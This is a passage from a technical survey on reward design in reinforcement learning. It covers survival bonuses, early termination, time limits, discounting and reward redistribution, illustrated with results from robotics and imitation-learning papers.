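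The researchers tested three programs that implement GAIL, with 15 training runs for each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. Someone who ran only one test could have concluded that a program worked perfectly, even though it would have behaved the same way whatever the expert did.

An algorithm that learned from comparisons between pieces of behaviour failed in a different way. It compared pieces of equal length and ignored that some of them led to an early ending. Because every step gave the same reward, the algorithm rated all the pieces equally, and the agent kept the random reward estimates it started with. Some runs matched the expert by luck, and others did no better than chance.

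Jena and colleagues tested what a constant teaches when an episode can end in more than one way. They used five small grid tasks:

- in the empty room, the agent has to reach a goal;
- in the key task, it has to fetch a key and open a door first;
- in the four-door task, it has to open the red door, but opening any door ends the episode;
- in the two-door task, it has to open a red door before a blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode;
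- in the lava task, touching the goal or the lava ends the episode.

The table gives success rates over 60 test runs, 20 for each of three trained agents.

| Reward on each step | Empty room | Key | Four doors | Two doors | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant +0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned, always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
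| Learned, always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned, with a reward for the absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Learned, positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

A constant penalty was enough to solve the empty room, where the goal is the only exit. In the four-door task, the agent went to the nearest door, which was red about a quarter of the time during training. In the two-door task, it never succeeded, as one would expect if it opened the blue door directly. Adding what the classifier had learned improved all of these results, but only when the constant part of the reward didn't stop the agent from finishing.

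The absorbing-state repair did poorly on the four-door task. Jena and colleagues attributed this to its use of one absorbing state for every kind of ending, which makes the reward after opening the wrong door the same as after opening the right one. They used their own version of the method and a different learning algorithm. With only three trained agents, the smaller differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 26 and 97 per cent is harder to dismiss.

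Their preferred formula, log D − log(1 − D), did badly in a later comparison. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang (2021) tested eight formulas on six simulated control tasks, with scores scaled so that 1 is roughly the expert's level. The always-positive logarithm scored at least 0.91 on every task. The always-negative one scored no more than 0.02 on Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and BipedalWalker, but 1.10 on HalfCheetah and 0.89 on Reacher. Results for log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign, followed a similar pattern, except that it scored 0.32 on BipedalWalker. Wang concluded that penalties cause problems much more often than bonuses.

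The choice of tasks explains much of this result. Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and BipedalWalker end when the robot falls, so a positive constant encourages the agent to do what the expert does and a negative one encourages it to fall. HalfCheetah and Reacher run for a fixed number of steps, so the sign of the constant cannot affect the best policy. Only BipedalWalker can also end in success, when the robot reaches the end of its course. Kostrikov, Jena and their colleagues found that positive rewards fail on tasks that end in success, but Wang's tasks were unlikely to reveal this failure.

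A large constant can interfere with learning even when its sign is right. Wang compared two functions as rewards: D, which ranges from 0 to 1, and eᴰ, which ranges from 1 to about 2.7. Both are positive, but the agent that received eᴰ got at least 1 even for steps that looked nothing like the expert's. It scored 0.56 on Hopper and 0.24 on Walker2d, while the agent that received D matched the expert on both. Wang suggested that the high minimum reward harms early training.

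### Minus one on every step until success

If reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode, a constant penalty on every step encourages the agent to get there quickly. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared this design with two alternatives on Reacher, a task in which a simulated two-joint arm must move its fingertip to a randomly placed target. The hard version has a smaller target than the easy one.

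| Formulation | Reward on each step | Length of episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | +1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | always 1,000 steps |
| Contact | +1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | always 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | until the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops |

In the minimum-time version, an arm that ran out of time moved to a new starting position, but the target stayed where it was and the penalties continued to accumulate. The agent was also penalized for the time the reset took. Unlike the agent in the pit example, it could not escape the penalties by failing. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that timed out three times and then needed 25 steps received −100 − 20 − 100 − 20 − 100 − 20 − 25 = −385.

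The researchers trained 30 agents on each formulation, using the same algorithm and settings. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward and somewhat more slowly with the contact reward. With −1 per step, they learned even more slowly and their progress varied more. Yet the finished minimum-time policies reached the target about three times faster on the easy task and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed inside the target longer when the test continued after they reached it.

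Part of this advantage is unsurprising because the minimum-time reward directly favored speed. Vasan and colleagues therefore also scored the policies on the other reward formulations. Under the guiding reward, minimum-time policies did about as well as policies trained on that reward in the easy task, and better in the hard one. Policies trained with the guiding and contact rewards scored poorly on the minimum-time task because they had trouble coming to a near stop at the target.

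But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The three formulations also differed in when an episode ended, and only one required the arm to stop. That requirement could explain some of the difference in how long the arm stayed on target. Arriving late also matters less in a 1,000-step episode that gives +1 for every step on the target. An agent that arrives ten steps late still gets nearly the full reward, while the same delay might double the total penalty for an agent trained with −1 per step.

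The main risk of the minimum-time design is that an untrained agent never reaches the goal. Vasan and colleagues measured this risk by counting how often a random policy reached the goal in 20,000 steps. In simulation, they varied this count by changing the time limit, and agents learned better when the random policy reached the goal more often. They proposed that ten successes are enough. With their settings, about one in eight of the batches of experience used to update the agent would then include a success.

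Four real robots learned from camera images without earlier training. Each robot received a reward of −1 per step until its target filled enough of the image.

| Robot | Target | Average hits before training | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | bean bag on a table | 13.0 | 60,000 |
| UR5 arm | red shape on a screen | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create, a mobile robot | green sticky note | 18.8 | 100,000 |
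| Vector, a small wheeled robot | its charger | 11 | 160,000 |

The robots learned all four tasks, with five training runs on each. They needed about 1 to 4.5 hours of experience, not counting resets and battery charging. Every task met the ten-hit rule, so the trials show that learning is practical above that level, but they didn't test any tasks below it. The designer can check whether a task meets the rule before training, and on these robots the check took 13 to 33 minutes.

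On the two real arms, the researchers also compared the minimum-time reward with a guiding reward based on how much of the target was visible and how close it was to the centre of the image. The minimum-time policies kept the target in view longer but were only marginally faster, so the two- to threefold gain seen in simulation did not carry over.

In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to rotate a crystal into a chosen orientation using images of how it scatters X-rays. They compared two reward designs, both of which gave +100 for reaching the target. The first was a dense reward that gave the agent points for each reduction in the angle to the target, with fewer points later in the episode. The second gave −1 per step. Over five training runs in simulation, agents with the step penalty learned more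 slowly but performed equally well by the end.

The design of the dense rewards may explain why these results differ. In the guiding version of Reacher, the episode continued for 1,000 steps regardless of when the arm arrived. In the crystal task, both versions ended on success, and the dense reward gave more reward for early progress, so agents trained on it had an incentive to finish quickly even without a step penalty. Oppliger and colleagues chose the dense reward for their system because it made learning faster and more reliable.

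## Survival bonuses and episodes that end on failure

Researchers usually train simulated walking robots with *early termination*, which ends the episode when the robot falls. The reward typically combines a fixed *survival bonus* for every step the robot stays upright, a reward for forward speed and a penalty for effort. Because the robot collects the bonus only until it falls, the bonus strongly affects what it learns. Depending on the sizes of these terms and the risk of falling, the robot may earn the most reward by walking, standing still or throwing itself forward.

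### The terms in two standard walkers

Gymnasium includes a two-legged robot called Walker2d and a Humanoid with arms, legs and a torso. According to Gym Library, Walker2d's reward on each step is the survival bonus plus the forward reward minus an effort penalty, which is a weight multiplied by the sum of the squared actions. The Humanoid's reward has the same form, with a tiny additional penalty for contact forces.

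| Term | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 1 × speed | 1.25 × speed |
| Survival bonus | 1 | 5 |
| Weight on effort | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Torso height that counts as upright | 0.8 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

The Walker2d values are Farama Foundation's listed defaults for version 5. The Humanoid's speed and effort weights are the version 5 values in Farama Foundation's *mo humanoid*, and its bonus and height range come from a version 4 example in TorchWM's *MuJoCo*. A Walker2d episode ends when the robot leaves its healthy range or reaches its time limit. The height range has to suit the robot's body. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* sets it to between 0.48 and 0.68 in an example with a four-legged robot.

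The stated goal of the Humanoid task is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling. Yet a Humanoid moving at 1 metre per second earns 1.25 per step for speed and 5 for being upright, so one that stood still would earn four-fifths as much positive reward. The speed reward equals the bonus for being upright only at 4 metres per second. The effort penalty is small by comparison. Each of the 17 torques lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so the penalty can't exceed 0.1 × 17 × 0.4² = 0.272 per step.

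### When standing still is worth more than walking

Suppose that the robot earns a bonus b on every step and an additional v on every step it walks, and ignore effort. Standing is safe and is worth b/(1 − γ). Walking carries a risk q of falling on each step, so the robot reaches its second step with probability 1 − q, its third with probability (1 − q)², and so on. The expected return from walking is

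(b + v) × [1 + γ(1 − q) + γ²(1 − q)² + …] = (b + v)/(1 − γ(1 − q))

The risk of falling works like a lower discount factor. Setting the two returns equal shows that standing is better once

b > v(1 − γ)/(γq)

With γ = 0.99, q = 0.01 and v = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.505. The robot's third option is to lunge forward and fall. Suppose a lunge lasts 20 steps and earns 1.5 per step for speed, three times as much as walking.

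| Survival bonus | Standing | Walking | Lunging | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25.1 | 27.3 | lunging |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30.2 | 29.1 | walking |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50.3 | 36.4 | walking |
| 1 | 100 | 75.4 | 45.5 | standing |

In this example, walking is best only for bonuses between about 0.07 and 0.505. The upper limit depends heavily on how often the robot falls. Standing becomes better than walking once the bonus exceeds 0.05 for a beginner that falls on one step in ten, but only above 5 for a good walker that falls on one step in a thousand. The same bonus can therefore suit a trained robot and still teach an untrained one to stand, after which it gets no practice at walking. For the Humanoid at 1 metre per second, with a bonus of 5 and γ = 0.99, walking is better than standing only if the robot falls less often than about once every 400 steps.

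*Learning to Locomote* tested survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on PyBullet's version of Walker2d. The researchers trained ten agents with each bonus and left the bonus out of the test scores to make the comparison fair. Agents trained with the default bonus of 1 scored far higher than the others. Without a bonus, agents fell forward and struggled to find a basic walking gait. With a bonus of 5, they balanced without taking a step.

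The paper describes both failures as local optima, meaning behaviours that small changes make worse even though a better behaviour exists. This fits the calculation, because a robot that never falls earns more by walking than by standing, whatever the size of the bonus, but it has to go through a period of frequent falls first. The experiment covers one robot, one learning algorithm and three widely spaced bonus values, so it shows that the bonus can be too small or too large, but not where the limits are.

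How easily the robot can stand also matters. In the default version of these tasks, the agent chooses the torque at each joint and has to keep adjusting it to stay balanced. Some designers let the agent choose target joint angles instead, and a simple controller works out the torques. A constant set of angles can then hold the robot upright, so the agent finds the survival bonus early and tends to get stuck standing still. In *Learning to Locomote*, this problem was worst in Walker2d. The researchers first trained the agent from a wider range of starting positions, for 180,000 steps, and returned to the normal start once it had learned a basic gait.

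### Collecting the bonus without doing the task

Competitors have a reason to look for ways to score well without doing the intended task. One competition used osim-rl, which simulates a human body with muscles, and asked entrants to make the body walk in the directions given by a map of target velocities. The positive rewards came from a survival bonus and from the duration of each footstep. In the GitHub discussion *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*, luckeciano warned that an agent could score well by stepping on the spot or by stretching one footstep over the whole episode. In one test, a single long footstep earned 47 points and lost only about 10 for effort and for departing from the target velocity.

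The competitor first claimed that the target velocity at the starting position was zero, which would have meant no penalty for standing there, but withdrew this when another user questioned it. Standing still did incur a penalty, but it was too small to matter much. The thread doesn't include a score for an agent that walked, so the claim that almost the whole reward was available without leaving the start is based on the competitor's reading of the formula. The suggested fix was to change the weights or add a term that rewards movement.

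A reward function can also contain an unlabelled survival bonus. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90-centimetre-tall humanoid robot to cross obstacles at a commanded velocity. On the hardest ground, such as stepping stones and balance beams, robots trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. The reward for matching the commanded speed was never enough to make them cross.

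The reward weights may explain why. The robot earned up to 2 per step for matching the commanded forward speed, up to 2 for matching the commanded rate of turn, and up to 1.1 for keeping its torso upright. If the command was to go straight ahead, a robot that stood still and upright matched the rate of turn perfectly and collected 3.1 per step. That amount acts as a survival bonus, so b = 3.1, and crossing the obstacle adds at most v = 2. Assuming γ = 0.99, crossing is better only if the robot falls less often than about once every 153 steps.

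Chen and colleagues added another 1.5 per step whenever the forward speed was between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. In the calculation, this raises v to 3.5, and crossing becomes worthwhile at a fall rate of about once every 88 steps. The wide band also lets the robot slow down to place its feet without losing the extra reward. This sacrifices some precision, since the new term gives the same reward at 30 per cent of the commanded speed as at 100 per cent. A more common remedy is to reward the robot for getting closer to a goal position, but this robot could not measure its position as it moved.

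### Two effects of ending the episode at a fall

Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) explained in *DeepMimic* that ending an episode early when the agent falls changes both its rewards and the experience it learns from. They trained simulated characters to copy recorded human movements, such as walking and backflips. On each step, the character received a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how closely it matched the recording.

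If a fall ends the episode, the character receives no further reward. Without early termination, it can still collect some reward on the ground. Peng and colleagues found that some characters fell over and mimed the movement lying down.

Ending episodes at a fall changes the experience used for training, because an untrained character falls almost at once and usually can't get up. If it falls after one second of a 20-second episode, 95 per cent of the data shows it struggling on the ground, and the neural network uses much of its capacity on situations that have little to do with the task. If the episode ends at the fall, the same amount of simulation gives 20 attempts at the movement instead of one.

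Peng and colleagues trained characters with and without early termination, then tested both groups without it. The scores are fractions of the highest possible return.

| Movement | With early termination | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

Most of the figures come from a single training run, although the researchers saw consistent behaviour when they repeated runs. The gap for the three acrobatic movements is large enough to take seriously. But the comparison removed both effects together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. A third group, in which the simulation continued after a fall but the reward was set to zero, could have separated them. The scores are also an imperfect measure of the behaviour. In another comparison, characters that always started from the beginning of the recording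 scored 0.730 on the backflip, although they made only a small hop backwards.

A robot that needs to learn to recover from a fall needs data from after the fall. Chen and colleagues therefore let episodes continue after their robot tipped more than 63 degrees from upright, with a 0.01 probability of ending on each step. This gave the robot about 100 steps on average, or two seconds, to regain its balance. Hard impacts to the torso ended the episode immediately, except in a random tenth of the simulations.

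### When ending the episode makes falling attractive

If an agent mostly incurs costs while it stays up, ending the episode when it falls can make falling the lowest-cost option, like the pit in the earlier example. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues showed this in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) with a pole that the agent has to balance upright. The cost on each step was the square of the pole's angle from vertical plus the square of the torque. The torque was the angle multiplied by a single number, θ, so the researchers could plot the cost of every possible policy as a curve.

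Without early termination, the best policy had θ at about −0.1, which pushes the pole back towards vertical. The curve had a second dip near θ = 0, where the agent applies no torque and lets the pole hang down, much like a humanoid that lies on the ground to save effort. Ending the episode when the angle exceeded 2 radians removed this dip, because the pole could no longer hang there. But a new dip appeared at θ = 0.5, where the agent pushes the pole in the direction it is already leaning, so that the episode ends sooner and the costs stop accumulating.

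For example, an unskilled controller might balance the pole for 200 steps at a reward of −0.2 per step, a total of −40, or let it fall in ten steps at an average of −2 per step, a total of −20. Falling gives the higher total reward. Balancing becomes better with a penalty above 20 for ending the episode, or with a survival bonus above about 0.105 per step, since balancing lasts 190 steps longer.

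Hämäläinen and colleagues found that either a bonus or a penalty smoothed the curve, but the designer has to tune its size. They suggested turning costs into positive rewards by default instead. In the pole task, an angle α then earns exp(−α²), which is 1 when the pole is vertical and falls towards 0 as it leans. Because this reward is never negative, the designer doesn't have to choose a bonus or a penalty. DeepMimic used rewards of this kind.

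But when the researchers searched for the best sequence of actions in the pole task, they made slower progress with the positive rewards than with the original costs. The formula also penalizes brief large errors less, because a squared cost grows without limit while a lost reward can't exceed 1. An agent could exploit this by giving up on one term and collecting the others. Chen and colleagues used positive rewards for following the commanded velocity, and their robots still halted in front of obstacles, so the method prevents deliberate falls but not excessive caution.

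### Repairs and what they cost

A designer whose reward includes many penalties can *clip* it by replacing any negative per-step total with zero. The agent then has no reason to end the episode early, because further steps can't reduce its cumulative reward. However, clipping hides differences between bad steps. If a robot earns 0.3 for speed, penalties of 0.5 bring its total to −0.2 and penalties of 2 bring it to −1.7, but after clipping it receives zero in both cases. An untrained robot may spend most of its time in this range, where reducing its penalties doesn't change its reward until the total becomes positive. For new robots, the Farama Foundation recommends starting with an effort weight of zero and raising it as needed, which avoids some of this problem.

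Another option is to multiply the terms instead of adding them. Unity made this change to the practice walkers in its machine-learning toolkit so that an agent would try to improve every term, not only the easiest ones. The earlier reward was a sum that included 0.02 times the speed towards the target and 0.01 times how well the head faced it. A walker that stood still and looked at the target earned as much from looking as it would have from moving at half a metre per second. With a product, a walker that scores 0 for speed and 1 for looking earns nothing.

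Multiplying reward terms requires them to be nonnegative, usually between 0 and 1, and gives an agent less guidance early in training. If the score for speed is 0.05, improving the score for looking from 0.5 to 1 raises the product by only 0.025, whereas it would raise a sum by 0.5. Adding more terms weakens the guidance further, since even five terms at 0.8 each have a product of 0.33.

A penalty for falling can make lunging worse than walking. In the example with γ = 0.99 and no survival bonus, a penalty of 10 lowers the return to 20.1 for walking and 19.1 for lunging, which makes walking the best option. The lunging robot is penalized after 20 steps, while the walking robot can fall later, when the penalty is discounted more. But if the penalty is above 50, standing still is better than walking. For a beginner that falls on one step in ten, standing still is better once the penalty exceeds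 5. A penalty large enough to stop a skilled robot from lunging can therefore lead a beginner to stand still instead of trying to walk.

The right penalty is even harder to choose when someone outside the task decides when an episode ends. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, studied this with a driving game in which the agent earned rewards for overtaking. A simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins and became more likely to end the ride as the coins accumulated, but the agent was never told why a ride had ended. In a second version, the researchers asked five people to stop recorded drives that made them uncomfortable. They trained a model on 512 of these endings and used it as the passenger. They also added hidden dislikes to four small arcade games.

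Their method estimates the hidden cost of each action by observing when episodes end and when they continue. It adds the recent costs to the agent's state and uses the estimated chance of surviving as a discount factor, much as the fall risk lowers the discount factor in the walking example. The table compares the method with a standard algorithm run with and without a fixed penalty for every ended episode. The scores exclude the penalties.

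| Method | Coins | Human endings | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Breakout | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Standard, fixed penalty | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Learned costs | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Learned costs, fixed penalty | 8.4 | 7.7 | 11.8 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 0.8 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs, and some varied so much between runs that small differences mean little. Even so, adding the fixed penalty to the learned costs clearly improved the score in Space Invaders and reduced it in Breakout. Learning the costs did better than the fixed penalty alone in every column, though only slightly in Asterix. It also made training 67 per cent slower on average.

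A designer who knows what the robot must avoid can make the ending depend on how badly it breaks the rules. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, did this for Solo-12, a four-legged robot with more than 60 limits on quantities such as joint torque, foot impact and body angle. On each step, their program calculates a termination probability for each limit:

δ = p × (size of the violation)/(largest recent violation)

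For each limit, δ is p times the ratio of the current violation to the largest recent one, where the ratio is capped at 1 and p is the highest termination probability the designer allows for that limit. The program takes the largest δ across all limits and multiplies the present and future rewards by 1 − δ. If p is 0.25 and a torque violation is half the largest recent one, δ is 0.125, and the robot loses an eighth of its expected future reward. A smaller violation loses less, so the robot can learn to reduce its violations gradually. The simulation continues after a violation, so the method lowers rewards as termination would but keeps the data that follows. Rewards must never be negative, since otherwise breaking a limit could increase the robot's total reward.

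Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for collisions and hard foot impacts, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for all other limits. When they set p to 1 for every limit, the robot earned no reward and learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always violates some limit and so never receives feedback. With the mixed settings, the robot earned an average return of 683 on flat ground in simulation and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. With an established method for learning with limits, it earned 593 and exceeded the torque limit 8 per cent of the time. Each figure comes from four training runs.

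The researchers then tested the policies on the real robot, with 40 attempts at each obstacle. The first version earned a reward for following the commanded velocity. It climbed stairs from the front every time but sideways in only 42.5 per cent of attempts. Its view of the terrain was worse when it moved sideways, and it often did not try to climb. In the second version, failing to follow the command counted as a violation, so a robot that stood still risked losing future reward. This version climbed the stairs sideways in 85 per cent of attempts, but it exceeded the torque limit 1.8 per cent of the time on that obstacle, compared with 0.3 per cent for the first version.

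## When in the episode the reward arrives

Discounting shrinks later rewards and penalties alike, so an agent can raise its return by collecting rewards early and delaying penalties. A designer can therefore change what an agent learns by moving a reward to a different point in the episode, even if the reward's size stays the same.

### A robot that waited and then ran

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away. Episodes lasted six seconds, and the robot earned its main reward only during the last one. At a distance of d metres from the target, it received

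1/(1 + d²) per second

The reward was 1 at the target, 0.5 one metre away and 0.04 five metres away. The robot could take any route at any speed, as long as it arrived in time. Throughout the episode, it also received penalties for joint torques, collisions and jerky movements, and these penalties were larger when it walked than when it stood.

The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target. To see why, suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, the journey takes 20, and each step of the journey carries a penalty of 1.

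| When the robot moves | Cost without discounting | Cost with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 steps | 20 | 18.2 |
| Last 20 steps | 20 | 3.0 |

The reward at the target arrives at the same time whether the robot waits or leaves at once, so waiting reduces the penalty for the journey without reducing the reward. If the episode ended on arrival, waiting would delay the reward as well as the penalty, so a robot whose journey was worthwhile would do best to leave at once.

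Running incurs a larger penalty than walking, but this only weakens the effect. If the penalty for each step is the square of the robot's speed, the robot minimizes its total discounted penalty over a fixed distance by multiplying its speed by 1/γ on every step. Over 200 steps with γ = 0.99, it would end up moving 7.4 times as fast as it started. Without discounting, a steady speed would minimize the total penalty.

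Setting γ to 1 would remove the incentive to wait, but Rudin and colleagues needed a lower value to keep PPO stable, so they added a stalling penalty of −1 whenever the robot moved slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than 0.5 metres from the target. In the example, each extra step of waiting saves 1 per cent of the journey's discounted cost. That saving is at most 0.18, so any stalling penalty above 0.18 per step makes it better to leave immediately.

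This penalty doesn't depend on the direction of movement, so a robot could avoid it by wandering about. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a similar late reward for a smaller robot, the Unitree Go1, and added a reward for speed. On each step, the robot earned more the faster it ran roughly towards the goal, and it earned the maximum when it was within half a metre of the goal. A robot that waited therefore lost reward from the first step. This suited their aim of making the robot run as fast as possible, whereas Rudin and colleagues wanted theirs to be free to use all the time available.

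### Stopping the last-moment lunge

A late reward can also encourage the robot to throw itself at the target. If only the final instant counted, a robot falling over the target would earn as much as one standing on it. The simulation resets before the fall has any consequences, but a real robot would crash. Rudin and colleagues therefore made the reward period long enough that the robot had to stop in a stable position to earn the full reward. With a period of one second, a robot that is at the target for only the last tenth of a second earns about a tenth of the reward for being there.

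He et al. split the position reward into two terms. One covered the last two seconds of the episode and fell off slowly with distance, to guide a robot that was still far away. Half a metre from the goal, it gave 94 per cent of its maximum. The other covered only the last second and gave 50 per cent of its maximum at that distance, which made it worthwhile to stop accurately. They also penalised the robot if its joints were far from a normal standing posture at the goal.

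### What the late reward made possible

Rudin and colleagues compared the late reward with two alternatives. One gave the same position reward throughout the episode, at a sixth of the rate to keep the maximum total the same. The other rewarded the robot for matching a commanded velocity. The table gives the hardest version of each terrain that the robots crossed in at least 95 per cent of simulated attempts.

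| Terrain | Velocity reward | Position reward throughout | Position reward in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of stairs | 0.22 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Length of obstacles | 0.35 m | failed | 0.85 m |
| Width of gap | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Depth of pit | 0.1 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

With a position reward throughout the episode, the robot gains by getting close as early as possible and loses reward if it slows down or takes a detour. The resulting movements were so aggressive that the researchers did not try them on the real robot. The late reward removes the pressure to get close early. However, the researchers didn't tune the position reward for use throughout the episode, so some of its disadvantage may come from poor settings.

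The late reward also made training less reliable, and changing the random seed could make a run fail. The value network had to predict a reward that came only at the end, and only if the robot hadn't crashed. A small extra reward for moving towards the target helped early in training. The program removed it once the robot earned half the maximum task reward, so it didn't restrict the final behaviour.

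### When the clock belongs in the state

Rudin and colleagues gave their robot the remaining time as an input and treated the six-second limit as the true end of the task. If a robot has to keep walking indefinitely and a time limit cuts off its run, the update should instead add the estimated value of the state it has reached, as Pardo and colleagues proposed.

Treating a time limit as a real ending distorts the value of a survival bonus. Suppose a robot that never falls earns 1 on every step, with γ = 0.99. Standing is then worth 100 at any time. If training treats a 200-step limit as a real ending, standing appears to be worth 86.6 at the start, 18.2 with 20 steps left and 1 on the last step. The robot's pose is the same each time, so an agent that can't observe the time receives contradictory targets for one state. Adding the discounted value beyond the cut-off restores the last target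 to 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

The problem can grow as the agent improves, because a robot that rarely falls reaches the time limit more often. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on 19 standard control tasks with and without the remaining time as an input. On several, including Walker2d and Humanoid, the two agents learned equally well at first, but then the one that couldn't observe the time stopped improving. Without discounting, it often did far worse, since the conflicting targets then differed even more. On Hopper, it sometimes learned to stay in place and collect the survival bonus.

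When a task has a deadline, knowing the time also lets the agent adjust its risks. Pardo and colleagues built a game in which a car has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue has a 50 per cent chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance, but also a 10 per cent chance of a crash, which ends the episode. Suppose the exit is one place away, and an overtaking car stays where it is in the remaining 10 per cent of cases.

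| Steps left | Queue now | Overtake now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% + 50% × 80% = 90% | 80% + 10% × 80% = 88% |

The car should overtake when one step is left, but queue first when two steps are left. PPO learned to do this when it could observe the time. When it couldn't, it learned a fixed mixture of the two actions that varied with the random seed.

Pardo and colleagues tested their correction for tasks without a deadline on one in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training runs stopped after 50 steps, usually enough for one target, while test runs lasted 1,000. Agents trained with the correction reached far more targets than those trained without it.

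The correction matters especially for algorithms that store experience and reuse it. In a grid task with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, Q-learning without the correction got much worse as the researchers enlarged its store of past experience. With the correction, it learned faster, and the size of the store made almost no difference. False endings are particularly misleading in this task because they treat the agent as if it had reached the goal. If the time limit stops an agent 30 steps from the goal, the target for its last move should be −1 − 30 = −31, ignoring discounting, but a program that treats the stop as an ending uses −1. Old experience contains many such errors from when the agent was still unskilled.

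### How often the agent acts

Designers usually specify rewards per step, so the reward an agent collects per second depends on how long they make each step. A survival bonus of 1 per step gives a robot 50 per second if it acts 50 times a second, but only 25 if it acts 25 times a second, while a reward for reaching a goal stays the same. The effect of the discount factor also depends on step length. With γ = 0.99, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, which is two seconds at 50 steps per second and four seconds at 25.

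Either effect can reverse the agent's preferences. In the first pair of options below, the robot receives a bonus of 1 per step, and rewards are not discounted. It can stand for 20 seconds, or reach a goal worth 700 after four seconds and end the episode. In the second pair, there is no bonus and γ is 0.99. The robot chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later.

| Option | 50 actions per second | 25 actions per second |
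|---|---|---|
| Stand for 20 seconds | **1,000** | 500 |
| Reach the goal after 4 seconds | 900 | **800** |
| Receive 10 after 1 second | **6.1** | 7.9 |
| Receive 30 after 4 seconds | 4.1 | **11.1** |

A designer who halves the rate can keep the preferences almost unchanged by squaring γ, from 0.99 to 0.9801, and raising the bonus from 1 to 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. Standing indefinitely is then still worth 1.99/(1 − 0.9801) = 100. One-off rewards, such as the goal reward, can stay the same.

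Experiments show that how often an agent chooses an action affects learning, but they don't isolate the reward's role. *Learning to Locomote* had simulated robots hold each action for one or more frames. Hopper and Walker2d learned best with a new action every frame, Ant with each action held for two frames, and Humanoid with three or four. HalfCheetah was not very sensitive to the number of frames. Holding actions longer makes control coarser, and in these experiments it also reduced the number of learning updates. With the paper's usual γ of 0.99 and 60 frames per second, holding each action for four frames instead of one would also extend how far the agent looks ahead from about 1.7 seconds to 6.7. Any of these changes could explain the results.

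### Moving a late reward to the steps that earned it

*Reward redistribution* divides a reward that arrives at the end of an episode among earlier steps. The aim is to speed up learning by rewarding the agent close to the actions that caused the reward. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) does this by training a neural network to predict, after every step, the episode's final reward. The reward for each step is the change in this prediction.

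Suppose an agent has to find a key and open a door, and it receives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if it succeeds.

| Event | Predicted final reward | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Episode begins | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent picks up the key | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Agent walks to the door | 0.7 | 0 on each step |
| Agent opens the door | 1 | 0.3 |

The redistributed rewards add up to 1, the same as the original reward. If the agent lost the key on the way, the prediction would fall from 0.7 to 0. The agent would then receive −0.7, for a total of 0.

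Without discounting, redistributing the reward can't change how policies rank, because each episode's total reward stays the same and so does every policy's average return. This holds even if the predictions are poor, because the method adds any difference between the actual reward and the redistributed total at the end. If the network predicted only 0.9 after the agent opened the door, the remaining 0.1 would arrive as a correction. With γ below 1, however, moving a reward earlier makes it worth more, so the ranking can change. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore assumed γ = 1.

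The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly the agent finds it. Learning is fastest when each step's reward equals the change it causes in the expected return. The expected future reward is then always zero, and the agent can judge an action by averaging the rewards that immediately follow it. The researchers proved that the return can be divided this way for any given policy. In general, though, the reward for a step has to depend on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, so it doesn't fit the usual Markov model.

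Later states often record what happened earlier. If the agent's state shows that it is holding a key, the network can predict success from any later state without detecting when the agent picked up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network the changes between consecutive states and a memory for storing important events.

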